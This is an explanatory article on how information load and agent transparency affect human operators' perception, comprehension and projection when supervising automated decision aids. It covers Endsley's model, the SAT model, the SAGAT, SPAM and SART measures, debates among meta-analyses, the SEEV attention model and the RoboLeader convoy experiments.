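# Perception, comprehension and projection in operators of automated decision aids, and how information load affects each

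## The three levels of situation awareness and what a decision aid adds

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will probably happen next. The concept belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early interest in it came from military aviation. The phrase was rare in print before the late 1980s. *State-of-Science* recounts that Mica Endsley and a few others published the pioneering papers at that time. Researchers have since applied the concept to air traffic control, power plants, hospitals and emergency services. It matters particularly for people who supervise automation, because they may have little to do for long stretches but must understand the situation at once when the software makes a mistake.

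### Endsley's three levels

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness is still the usual one, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts it. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and ...", Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

For example, an operator might be monitoring a military convoy from a control station, with the planned route drawn on a map, when a hazard icon appears beside a bridge. Perception means noticing the icon and reading that it marks gunfire on the north bank. Comprehension means realising that the planned route crosses that bridge, so the convoy will come within range of the gunman. Projection means working out that the lead vehicle will reach the bridge in about twenty minutes, and judging whether the gunman will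 still be there and so whether the route will be safe. The "volume of time and space" for this operator is the roads the convoy could take over the next hour or so. An icon in the next province falls outside it, so missing that icon does no harm.

Each level can fail separately. The operator may be busy on the radio and never see the icon, or see it but mistake the bridge for another, or understand the threat but misjudge the convoy's speed. In all three cases the convoy drives onto the bridge, so experimenters can learn little from the outcome alone about what the operator knew. They therefore ask operators questions, called probes, during the task, with separate probes for each level.

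In a 1995 paper, Endsley called situation awareness "a state of knowledge" and distinguished it from situation assessment, the scanning and reasoning by which people reach that state. Two operators can know the same thing about a bridge, one from studying the map and the other because a colleague mentioned it.

In Endsley's model, each level depends on the one before it. An operator who has not seen the icon has nothing to interpret, and one who does not realise that the route uses the bridge has no reason to calculate an arrival time. Comprehension is necessary for projection but not sufficient. An operator may understand the threat perfectly well and have no time left to think ahead, so under the model comprehension can improve while projection gets worse. Some scores in the RoboLeader experiments, a pair of convoy studies from the US Army Research Laboratory, roughly fit that pattern.

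People do not have to go through the levels in order, as Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* states. An operator who knows from earlier missions that this bridge draws fire at dusk may expect trouble first and look for the icon afterwards. Psychologists call such stored knowledge of how things work a mental model. Experienced people use it to fill gaps in what they have perceived, though they sometimes fill them wrongly.

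The model has had many critics. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that their objections rested on misreadings, and reviewed several rival accounts. One of these, distributed situation awareness, locates awareness in a whole system of people and equipment rather than in one person. An older complaint is that the concept is circular, because the operator's error is explained by a loss of awareness and then taken as proof of that loss. Measuring awareness separately from performance avoids this problem, provided the two turn out to be related. The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This count shows that the link exists in many settings, but not how often researchers looked for it and found nothing.

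Some recent work, such as *AI Awareness* (2025), also uses "situational awareness" to mean what an AI model registers about its own circumstances and surroundings, rather than what a human operator knows.

### What a decision aid changes

A decision aid, or agent, is software that recommends an action which a human operator accepts or rejects. In the convoy example, a message might propose the eastern road instead of the bridge. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on people working with automation. In six of them, participants responded to proposals like this one. Participants playing air traffic controllers accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. Airline pilots, working as ground operators, checked alternative landing sites suggested by a flight planner. In the other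 eleven, participants either supervised automation that acted by itself or simply watched it.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the possible outcomes of an operator's response to a recommendation in a small matrix. Accepting a correct recommendation is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting a wrong one is misuse, usually called automation bias when the operator had the means to see the mistake. Overriding a wrong recommendation is the right move only if the operator then picks something better, which requires knowing about the alternatives as well as knowing that the agent is wrong. An operator who correctly rejects the recommended eastern road but sends the convoy down a mined track has still failed.

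A good aid gives its operator less and less reason to keep up with the roads. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely a supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively when it fails. In human factors, an operator is "out of the loop" when they have stopped following the situation because the automation handles it.

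An aid also adds something new to be aware of, namely itself. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, accordingly distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the agent, and adds awareness of the teamwork between them. A designer who wants to help the convoy operator can put two kinds of information on the screen:

- Task information describes the environment the operator works in: the hazards along both roads, the condition of the bridge, the position of other units.
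- Agent transparency is how much the agent shows of its aims, its reasoning and its expectations.

"Transparency" has two meanings in engineering, which can be confusing. Van de Merwe and colleagues call them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". An operator sees through a machine when its controls are so responsive that the operator may forget it is there, as can happen when steering a remote robot. An operator sees into a machine when the display makes its workings visible, and this is the meaning used in research on decision aids. Within this meaning, the National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a retrospective account of the logic behind an action or recommendation. Their committee expects operators under time pressure to decide mainly on the real-time display, and explanations to help mainly later, by improving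 the operator's mental model.

Task information and agent transparency are easy to define separately but harder to separate in practice. A message such as "Take the eastern road: gunfire at the bridge" gives the agent's reason and also reports a fact about the bridge. If the map already showed the gunfire, the operator learns only that the agent took it into account; otherwise, the message also adds task information. An experiment on transparency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the participants could see. The two RoboLeader experiments are useful partly because they varied the agent's reasoning within each experiment and the route information between experiments.

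### The SAT model

Much of this research is based on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed at the Army Research Laboratory in 2014. They define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". They took the model's three-part structure from Endsley and combined it with a standard way of describing software agents, by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and with an earlier proposal that operators should be able to see an automated system's purpose, process and performance.

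At the first SAT level the display presents what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The second level adds why, meaning the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that shaped it. At the third level comes what the agent expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those forecasts. Set beside Endsley's levels, with invented details for the convoy, the scheme looks like this:

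| Level | What the operator knows (Endsley) | What the display shows (SAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception: there is a gunfire icon beside the bridge | Proposed action: take the eastern road |
| 2 | Comprehension: our route crosses that bridge, so the convoy would come under fire | Reasoning: the eastern road avoids the gunfire, and there is enough fuel for it |
| 3 | Projection: we would get there before the area is clear, so the route will not be safe | Expected outcome: arrival ten minutes late, 80 per cent chance of no attack |

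The SAT levels are easy to confuse with Endsley's because of their numbering. Endsley's levels describe what is in a person's mind, which Chen and colleagues call cognitive requirements, while the SAT levels describe what is on a screen, which they call transparency requirements. The SAT levels also need not be cumulative. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, and can decide sensibly without the reasoning in between. In Endsley's model, a person cannot skip comprehension and go straight from perception to projection.

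So a display can carry Level 3 information while the operator has no Level 3 awareness. The operator may not read the forecast, or may read it and be able to repeat "80 per cent" when asked without knowing what it depends on. In the second case, the operator knows what the agent predicts but has not projected the situation independently. If an old report makes the agent's forecast wrong, only someone with an independent projection of the road ahead can notice.

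Conversely, people doing a very familiar task can often tell what an agent is about to do from its visible behaviour alone, according to *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), which also treats transparency levels as distinct from human awareness.

Information at one level can also affect awareness at another. A review by the Army group, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes an experiment with a simulated robotic mule where adding the robot's forecasts to the display improved participants' comprehension of its reasons as well as their ability to predict it. Such studies are also hard to compare because experimenters have disagreed about which information belongs to which SAT level, according to an earlier review that van de Merwe and colleagues summarise. Two displays with the same label may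 therefore hold different information.

The 2018 paper also revised the model, on the grounds that agents were becoming less like tools and more like teammates. In the revised model, transparency is two-way. Suppose the agent has planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the display includes the agent's reasoning, the operator can spot the outdated constraint and tell the agent to ignore it. The revision also links the three levels in loops. A new plan changes the reasoning and the forecast, and a failed forecast sends the agent back to planning. One change of plan can therefore give the operator new information at every level at once.

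### Information load and workload

Information load is the amount of information that the task and the agent together give an operator to process. Workload is the mental effort the work demands, which *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* defines as the portion of a person's mental capacity that the task requires. *Human Mental Workload* catalogues dozens of competing definitions, but many of them share this idea of limited resources meeting demands. A designer can count the icons and messages on a screen, but has to infer workload from questionnaires or from signs such as pupil size and eye movements.

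In 2014, Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency, since a more transparent display gives the operator more to read. They thought good design could offset part of the increase, for instance by having the agent calculate the chance of success so that the operator does not have to. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that operators don't have to remember or guess information that is on the screen.

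On the whole, the experiments have favoured the more optimistic expectation. Among the studies in their review that reported workload results, only two found an increase with transparency, and neither result is dramatic. In one, participants looked at the displays for longer. In the other, a questionnaire score rose mainly because of its item on physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading. In two other experiments, licensed nuclear plant operators reported lower workload when their displays and alerts showed what automatic components were doing. The National Academies found a similarly mixed record, in which one study reported a rise after designers added uncertainty information and five publications reported no rise in perceived workload.

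Performance tends to be best at moderate workload, and bored operators make mistakes too, so low workload is not a goal in itself. An unchanged workload score is also weak evidence that extra information had no ill effect. Operators can hold their effort steady by skimming messages or neglecting another part of the job, and a questionnaire about effort does not measure what they left undone. For example, a convoy operator could rate two missions as equally tiring but, on one of them, never have worked out when the lead vehicle would reach the bridge.

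## How each level is measured, and whether the scores are distinct

Experimenters measure situation awareness by asking operators about the situation and checking their answers against what was happening in the simulator at the time. They choose when to ask and whether the operator may look at the screen while answering. Depending on these choices, the same question, such as one about a bridge, can test what operators know, what they remember or how fast they can find an icon on a map.

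### The main methods

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the late 1980s, the experimenter freezes the simulation several times at unpredictable moments and blanks the screens. During each freeze, the operator answers questions from memory. A convoy operator might have to mark the hazards on an empty map and pick out the ones that threatened the route. The mission then resumes where it stopped.

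Answering during a freeze takes no time away from the mission, so a busy operator gets the same chance to answer as an idle one. The usual complaint is that SAGAT depends on memory. An operator who knows where to find the fuel reading has little reason to memorise it, and loses marks for not remembering it. The freeze also interrupts the work, and a real control room cannot stop for it. A less obvious problem is that operators may make projections during the freeze that they never made during the mission. For example, an operator who remembers the convoy's distance and speed can work out its arrival time while the screen is blank, and the experimenter then wrongly credits them with having anticipated it.

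Durso and colleagues proposed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in 1998 as an alternative. The display stays visible and the mission keeps running. A prompt appears or a phone rings, and the operator accepts it when they have a moment to spare. The experimenter asks the question only after that, and records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The experimenter also records how long the operator took to accept the prompt, which mostly reflects how busy they were. An operator who is following the situation should answer quickly, either from memory or after a glance at the right part of the screen, while one who has lost track has to search, which takes longer.

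SPAM therefore treats knowing where to look as part of awareness, which suits supervisors who always have a screen in front of them. But it samples calm moments better than busy ones. Some experimenters withdraw a question if the operator has not accepted it within two minutes, and the withdrawn questions will tend to come from periods when awareness was most likely to fail. If a fuller display makes operators accept fewer questions, their average score could hold steady while their awareness gets worse. Response times are also ambiguous, because a careful operator who double-checks the map will look less aware than a hasty one. The questions also direct operators' attention, since anyone who has just read "Is there a hazard near the bridge?" will look at the bridge.

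Experimenters can also embed probes in the task as messages, as they did in the RoboLeader experiments. A commander might text the convoy operator to ask which road is safer, as a real commander would. This is the least artificial method, and it needs neither a freeze nor a separate prompt. But the probes compete for attention with everything else on the screen and add to the information load. When an operator leaves one unanswered, the experimenter cannot tell whether they did not know the answer or did not have time to give it.

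The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, contains no questions of fact. Operators rate themselves after the mission. In the short version they give marks from 1 to 7 for the demand the situation placed on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding. The experimenter combines the three ratings:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

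In studies of information load, the score from this formula can fall even when the operator's reported understanding hasn't changed. Suppose an operator rates understanding at 5, supply at 4 and demand at 3. The score is 5 − (3 − 4) = 6. If a more crowded display raises demand to 6 and the other ratings stay the same, the score halves to 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. SART also doesn't score perception, comprehension and projection separately.

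A deeper problem with self-ratings is that people cannot report what they do not know they missed. An operator who never saw the gunfire icon will feel well informed. Ratings made after the mission also tend to follow the result, so an operator whose convoy got through safely may conclude that they had understood the roads all along. Endsley pooled comparisons between self-ratings and objective measures in *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020) and found that the two diverge. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for probes, but they are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence, because an operator who feels well informed has little reason to check the agent's advice.

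### Which level a question tests

Question writers usually start with the operator's goals and work out what information those goals require. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) gives the example of an air traffic controller who has to prevent collisions and near misses. The controller's Level 1 awareness covers the airspace and the aircraft in it. A Level 2 question could be which two aircraft are on conflicting courses, and a Level 3 question could be how soon they will be too close together.

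For the convoy operator, one question at each level might look like this:

| Level | Question | Options | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is the gunfire icon? | North bank; south bank; eastern road; nowhere on the map | The simulator's log |
| 2 | Which part of the planned route is within the gunman's range? | The village; the bridge; the tunnel; none of it | The log, plus the route and the range of the weapon |
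| 3 | If the convoy keeps its route and speed, when will it come within range? | In about 5 minutes; in about 20; in about 40; never | A run of the simulation from that moment |

The level a question measures depends on the operator's display as well as the question's wording. If the agent's display includes the line "Arrival at bridge: 20 minutes", the operator can answer the third question by reading that line, which makes it close to a perception question. This complicates experiments on agent transparency in which only one group sees the agent's forecasts, because that group may be able to read answers that the other group has to work out by projection. A higher SA3 score in the group with the forecasts may therefore mean that they knew more about the future without having thought harder about it.

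Experimenters must also decide what counts as a correct answer to a Level 3 question. If the gunman leaves after ten minutes, an operator who predicted an attack was wrong, even though that was the best forecast the evidence allowed. The wording in the table avoids this problem by asking only about the convoy's own movement. With a question like "Will the convoy come under attack?", the experimenter has to choose whether to mark answers against what happened or against what a well-informed expert would have expected.

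Differences in difficulty also complicate comparisons between levels. Questions about the future tend to be harder because the operator has to hold several facts in mind and often do some arithmetic. If a fuller display lowers SA3 scores but doesn't change SA1 scores, projection may be more fragile than perception, or scores may simply fall more on hard questions than on easy ones. Experimenters can check by including a few difficult perception questions, such as the exact position of a minor icon, and some easy questions about the future. They also need to avoid Level 1 questions that nearly everyone gets right, since a score that starts at 95 per cent has almost no room to rise.

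### Scoring and guessing

The simplest score is the proportion of questions the operator answers correctly. Some experimenters instead add a point for each right answer, subtract one for each wrong answer, and give zero for a blank.

Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question averages 0.25 if the experimenter scores by proportion correct. Under the plus-or-minus-one rule, the average is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × −1) = −0.5. Examiners who want random guessing to average zero deduct only a third of a point for a wrong answer, which gives (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × −1/3) = 0.

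Over twenty such questions, these are the average results for three operators who answer everything:

| Scoring rule | Guesses all 20 | Knows 12, guesses 8 | Knows all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Plus or minus one | −10 | 8 | 20 |
| Plus one, minus one third | 0 | 12 | 20 |

Only the last rule recovers the number of answers that the operator in the middle column knew. But the first two rules are equivalent for comparing groups as long as everyone answers every question. With c right answers out of n, the plus-or-minus-one score is c − (n − c) = 2c − n, which increases linearly with the proportion correct.

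This equivalence no longer holds when operators leave questions blank. Under plus-or-minus-one scoring, an operator does best to answer only when they are more than 50 per cent sure, while under proportion-correct scoring they should always guess. Two operators with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores if one is more willing to guess. A heavier information load may change how many questions operators skip, so it helps if experimenters report wrong answers and blanks separately.

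Comparing levels is even riskier when the questions have different numbers of options. On a yes-or-no question, guessing averages 0.5 if the score is the proportion correct, and zero if a right answer scores plus one and a wrong answer minus one. If the perception questions have four options and the projection questions have two, an operator who knows nothing will appear better at projection than at perception. Comparing the same level between two displays is safer, because the questions and the odds of guessing correctly stay the same.

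Luck also affects the scores, because many experiments can fit in only a few probes per level. Someone guessing at random on four questions with four options each gets at least two right about 26 per cent of the time. Averaging over many participants evens out this luck for the group, but each individual's score remains rough.

### Can comprehension rise while projection falls?

Experimenters generally report SA1, SA2 and SA3 side by side, which suggests that the scores measure three different things. But all three could be rough measures of a single quality, such as the operator's alertness or skill.

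The natural way to find out is to see how closely the scores correlate, but the answer is easy to misread. Random error in either score pulls the correlation down, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

A score's reliability is the share of its variation that does not come from random error. If SA2 and SA3 measured exactly the same thing, but each score had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between them would be only 0.5, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of two distinct abilities. Scores built from a handful of probes can be that unreliable, so a modest correlation between levels is weak evidence about whether they are distinct.

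A more informative test is to change something, such as the amount of information shown, and see whether the scores respond differently. If extra information raises comprehension (SA2) scores but leaves projection (SA3) scores unchanged, the projection questions may just have been too hard or too few to register an improvement. If SA2 rises and SA3 falls by more than chance would explain, a single underlying quality cannot easily account for both changes. Even then, the cause could be the subject of the questions rather than their level. For example, if the comprehension questions were about the road and the projection questions were about the agent's next move, extra information about the road might draw the operator's attention away from the agent. That shift in attention, rather than any difference between comprehension and projection, would then make the scores diverge.

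Endsley's model does allow the two scores to move in opposite directions, even though projection depends on comprehension. Let c be the share of hazards that an operator understands, and q the share of those for which they also work out what will happen next. Leaving guesses aside:

SA3 = c × q

Suppose that extra map information raises comprehension, c, from 0.60 to 0.80, but the additional reading leaves less time to think ahead, so q falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Projection, the product of c and q, then falls from 0.45 to 0.40 even though comprehension has improved by a third. The model would have fit a rise in projection just as well, so this result neither contradicts nor confirms it.

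A stricter test would pair a comprehension question with a projection question about the same hazard. If projection requires comprehension, operators who do not realise that their route crosses the bridge should have to guess when they will come within range of the gunman, and with four options about 25 per cent of them should guess correctly. A much higher figure would mean that people were reaching correct projections in some other way.

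An operator can project correctly without comprehension in at least two ways. They can read the agent's forecast, which requires no understanding of the road, or they can rely on habit, having been shot at near this bridge on the last three missions. Endsley's theory allows for habit, which makes it harder to refute, because an experimenter who found correct projection without comprehension could always attribute it to a mental model.

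### Objections to the concept, and the replies

Much of the criticism concerns the concept of situation awareness rather than the probes, but it affects what researchers can conclude from a score. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach valued the term as a description of a phenomenon, because it directs attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters. He objected to using it as a cause, which he thought risked circular reasoning. As an explanation, he wrote, it is "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would eventually hold research back.

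Separate probes deal with only part of this objection. If SA3 falls when a display gets busier, experimenters can fairly report that operators predicted events less accurately with the busier display. Adding that this happened because operators had lost Level 3 awareness only repeats the finding. An explanation would need a separate measurement, such as the time operators spent reading messages.

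Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that human factors relies too heavily on folk models, or everyday explanations with scientific-sounding names. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax their guard around reliable automation. They complained that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also thought that folk models could not be falsified and that people applied them to situations they were never meant for.

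Dividing a broad idea into three levels, each with its own questions, partly addresses the complaint about labels. But projection is still a broad label. An operator may give the wrong arrival time because they misremembered the speed or because they had no time to calculate the answer, and the SA3 score is the same either way.

Dekker and Hollnagel recommended paying less attention to uncertain inner states and more to what people visibly do. For a convoy operator, that might mean recording whether they opened the map before accepting a new route. Such records do not depend on memory or lucky guesses, and more of them would be useful. But they cannot entirely replace probes, because an operator can look straight at an icon and misunderstand it.

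The argument about folk models continues. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, wrote that Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan had "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique in 2008. In the 2008 reply, Parasuraman and his colleagues pointed to the many experiments on situation awareness, workload and trust, and argued that researchers can define and measure all three. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept has no scientific content, but a weaker answer to the point about falsification, because a large literature can grow around an idea that no result would count against.

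Advocates of distributed situation awareness have a different objection. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On this view, Dekker came to doubt the whole concept because he had tacitly adopted one version of it. In the convoy, the agent may track fuel while the operator tracks intelligence reports, and the mission can go well without either having the full picture. A probe about fuel would then record the operator's sensible division of labour with the agent as a failure.

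That is a fair warning about which questions to ask, but the individual operator's knowledge still matters, particularly when the operator's job is to catch the agent's mistakes. If the agent has the wrong fuel figure for a convoy and nobody else knows the right one, nobody can correct the error, even if knowledge is normally shared out across the system.

In her 2015 reply, Endsley answered the charge that her model is static by pointing to its feedback loop, in which people act on what they know, the action changes the situation, and they then have something new to perceive. She also discussed situated awareness, a theory in which people keep only part of the picture in their heads and look up the rest on their displays when they need it. Anyone who accepts that theory has a reason to prefer SPAM to SAGAT, because SAGAT blanks the screen, which removes part of what the operator was using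 to stay aware.

In *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on the reply, Flach contrasted two ways of thinking about the mind. One concentrates on mental structures and tends to treat mind and world as separate systems. The other, which he traced to a "triadic" view of meaning, treats the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands. If the second is right, an operator who ignores a harmless icon is doing the job well, and a test that deducts marks for this measures the wrong thing. Basing questions on the operator's goals, as SAGAT's users try to do, reduces that risk.

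### How well the scores predict performance

If situation awareness matters for performance, operators who do better on the probes should generally also do better at the task. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares SAGAT and SPAM on whether scores predict performance, whether scores respond to things like training and expertise (sensitivity), and whether the questioning itself affects performance or workload (intrusiveness).

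Endsley and Sasangohar summarise it as a meta-analysis of 243 studies. Of those that used objective measures, 89 per cent found that the scores predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, which is fairly strong for psychology. The averages were 0.53 for questions at the end of a trial, 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

These figures depend heavily on how Endsley chose the results to include. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined the 46 published papers in the part of the review on prediction. The lead author and several co-authors worked at the Army Research Laboratory, the organisation behind the RoboLeader experiments. They found that Endsley had given a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, so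 a paper with ten correlations got the same mark whether one or all ten met that test.

The effect of this rule is easy to calculate. The typical paper had 24 participants and tested three correlations for each measure of awareness. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is:

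1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Under this rule, most papers therefore count as successes even if the relationship is moderate and most individual tests would miss it. But if there were no true correlation, three tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one positive result only about 14 per cent of the time. A success rate of 89 per cent is therefore decent evidence that awareness and performance are related in some way, but not that they are closely related.

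A more serious problem with the average of 0.46 is that Endsley left out non-significant correlations. In a study of 24 people, a correlation below about 0.27 cannot reach even the 10 per cent threshold that she accepted as marginal, so small correlations were almost always left out. When Bakdash and colleagues put back every correlation that the papers reported in detail, they had 241 results from 38 usable papers, with an average of 0.29. Filtering by significance would have discarded 124 of those results.

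Filtering also inflated the SAGAT figure more than the SPAM figure, so SAGAT's apparent lead over SPAM in predicting performance is uncertain. Even 0.29 may be too high, since fourteen of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving details, typically because they were not significant. Ten papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, which makes results look more certain than they are. One of these had ten participants but reported a correlation as though it had more than fifty.

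Endsley filtered the correlations because not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance, which is true. Knowing where the gunman is should help an operator choose a road, but there is no reason it should help them answer the radio faster. Averaging the two correlations would understate the value of knowing about the gunman. But researchers have to decide which pairs of measures are relevant before seeing the results. If they use statistical significance to decide, they will treat any correlation that fails to support the theory as irrelevant, and no result can count against the theory.

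A larger meta-analysis by an overlapping team, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2021), collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. The plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness and performance were closely linked in some settings and unrelated or slightly opposed in others. Endsley and Sasangohar objected in 2025 that Bakdash's group had ignored the logical connections between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance, and they repeated the figure of 0.46.

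The 2020 reanalysis partly tests that objection. If mismatched pairs were the main reason for low correlations, results should vary a great deal within each paper, because relevant pairs would have high correlations and irrelevant ones low. The true correlations varied about twice as much between papers (a standard deviation of 0.21) as within them (0.11). Mismatches probably explain some of the spread, but differences between experiments in their tasks, participants or questions seem to explain more. Some of those experiments may have had no relevant performance measure at all, which would also be a mismatch.

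More recent work points towards the lower estimate. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Of the seven influences it examined, task type was the most strongly associated with awareness, which is a reason for caution in comparing scores from a convoy simulator with scores from a control tower.

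The difference between 0.46 and 0.26 is large enough to matter to a designer. If the true figure is 0.46, an operator who scores one standard deviation above average on the probes, better than about 84 per cent of colleagues, should on average perform better than about 68 per cent of them. If it is 0.26, that drops to about 60 per cent. Both figures describe differences between people, so a display that raises everybody's comprehension score may improve their decisions by less than these figures imply, or not at all, if the operators who did well on the probes were already more capable.

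## Perception: how added information redirects attention

In the two RoboLeader experiments, participants took a simulated convoy through three missions while looking out for hostile targets. An agent called RoboLeader recommended routes, and participants accepted or rejected its advice at 18 decision points. They watched seven windows on one 22-inch monitor: a map, a feed of messages from the agent, another from the commander, and four camera views from the convoy's vehicles. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so an operator reading a message cannot also search a camera view for gunmen. To look at added information, operators have to spend less time looking at something else.

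Operators often miss changes in things they have stopped looking at. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) drew on 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events, and linked many aircraft accidents partly to inconspicuous changes outside the area where the pilot was looking. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, observed 61 anaesthesiologists putting a breathing tube into a mannequin. During that step, the doctors spent more than 90 per cent of their looking time on the patient and less than 1 per cent on the monitoring equipment, while the simulated heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats per minute. Awareness scores were low among both junior and senior doctors, though none was being careless, since inserting the tube required them to look at the patient.

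### The SEEV model

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when they supervise several displays. It has four factors:

- Salience is how strongly a part of the display catches the eye, for example by flashing.
- Effort is the work of looking there, such as turning the head.
- Expectancy is how often the operator expects to find something new there.
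- Value is how much the information matters to the operator's goals.

The usual form is a weighted sum, which *Integrating the HFACS Framework and Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* treats as an estimate of the probability that someone will attend to a given area:

attractiveness = (s × salience) − (ef × effort) + (ex × expectancy) + (v × value)

Researchers choose the weights s, ef, ex and v or fit them to data. Salience and effort depend on the display, while expectancy and value depend mainly on what the operator knows. Researchers can therefore set s and ef to zero and use the remaining terms as a benchmark for where a well-informed expert should look. If operators look at a flashing panel much more than the benchmark predicts, the panel is probably too conspicuous.

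The model predicted pilots' gaze well in a realistic 747 cockpit, where Wickens, Sebok and Bzost found a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual distribution of attention. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built the model's four factors into NASA software that simulates an operator, so designers can look for problems before anyone uses the real display.

Suppose a convoy operator has only a camera feed and a map, and the designer then adds a text panel for the agent's messages. With invented ratings from 1 to 3 and every weight set to 1, the attractiveness of each area is:

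| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Text panel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If operators divide their time in proportion to attractiveness, the camera gets 6/10 of it, or 60 per cent, before the panel is added and 6/15, or 40 per cent, afterwards. Over a 30-minute mission, the operator watches the camera for 12 minutes instead of 18, and should miss more of what passes in front of it.

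Suppose the agent's messages become longer and harder to interpret, and the operator stops trying to check its routes. The values of the map and the panel both drop from 3 to 1, so their attractiveness falls to 2 and 3 respectively. The camera's share rises to 6/11 (about 55 per cent). The screen shows more information than before, but the operator is watching the road more closely. Perception of the surroundings can therefore improve as information load rises, if the operator gives up part of another task.

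The model fits either outcome, so it explains little unless researchers set the ratings before looking at the results. Grundgeiger and colleagues asked three anaesthesia experts to set the ratings for their study.

*Supporting dynamic change detection* tested a panel that logged changes on a radar screen in a naval air defence experiment. The panel helped participants when detecting changes was their only task. When they also had three other subtasks, they missed more changes, defended their ship less effectively and reported a higher workload with the panel than without it. The radar display was slightly smaller when the panel was present, which may have contributed, although the aircraft icons stayed the same size.

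### Neglect or an easier decision?

Experiment 1 in Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, produced a similar puzzle. Its 60 participants, 20 in each condition, saw hazards on their current route but not on the alternative that RoboLeader proposed. One group received bare recommendations, another also received the reason, and the group in the most transparent condition received the reason and the age of the report behind it. These are the average results:

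| Measure | No reasons | Reasons alone | Reasons and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA1 score | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Wrong acceptances, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Hostile targets detected | 44.45 | 45.05 | 44.75 |
| Rating of time pressure | 55.50 | 61.75 | 45.75 |
| Rating of frustration | 49.25 | 48.50 | 34.00 |
| Trust in the agent | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

Participants who saw both the reasons and the age of the report perceived more of their surroundings than those who saw only the reasons, but they accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations.

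The difference in SA1 is modest. Each participant was asked 18 perception questions over three missions. With plus-or-minus-one scoring and no blanks, a score of 3.85 would mean about 11 right answers and a score of 0.10 about 9. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = .019), though the overall test across all three groups fell just short of significance (p = .056). The most transparent condition and the condition without reasons differed by only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Perception did not rise steadily with transparency, and much of the puzzle comes from the middle group's low score. Spatial ability predicted SA1 scores, but it does not explain the gap between the two groups that saw reasons, because they had the same average on the spatial visualisation test.

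Wright and colleagues suspected that participants had neglected the route task and watched the scene instead, which they called an "intertask trade-off". The extra information might instead have made the route decision easier, leaving participants more time to watch the scene, but they thought this unlikely because decisions had got worse.

The trust ratings fit the neglect explanation, since people who trust an agent have less reason to check it. The experiment's design also makes neglect plausible. In each mission, two of the commander's updates meant the operator should override RoboLeader. An operator who was watching the cameras and missed either update could easily have accepted a bad route.

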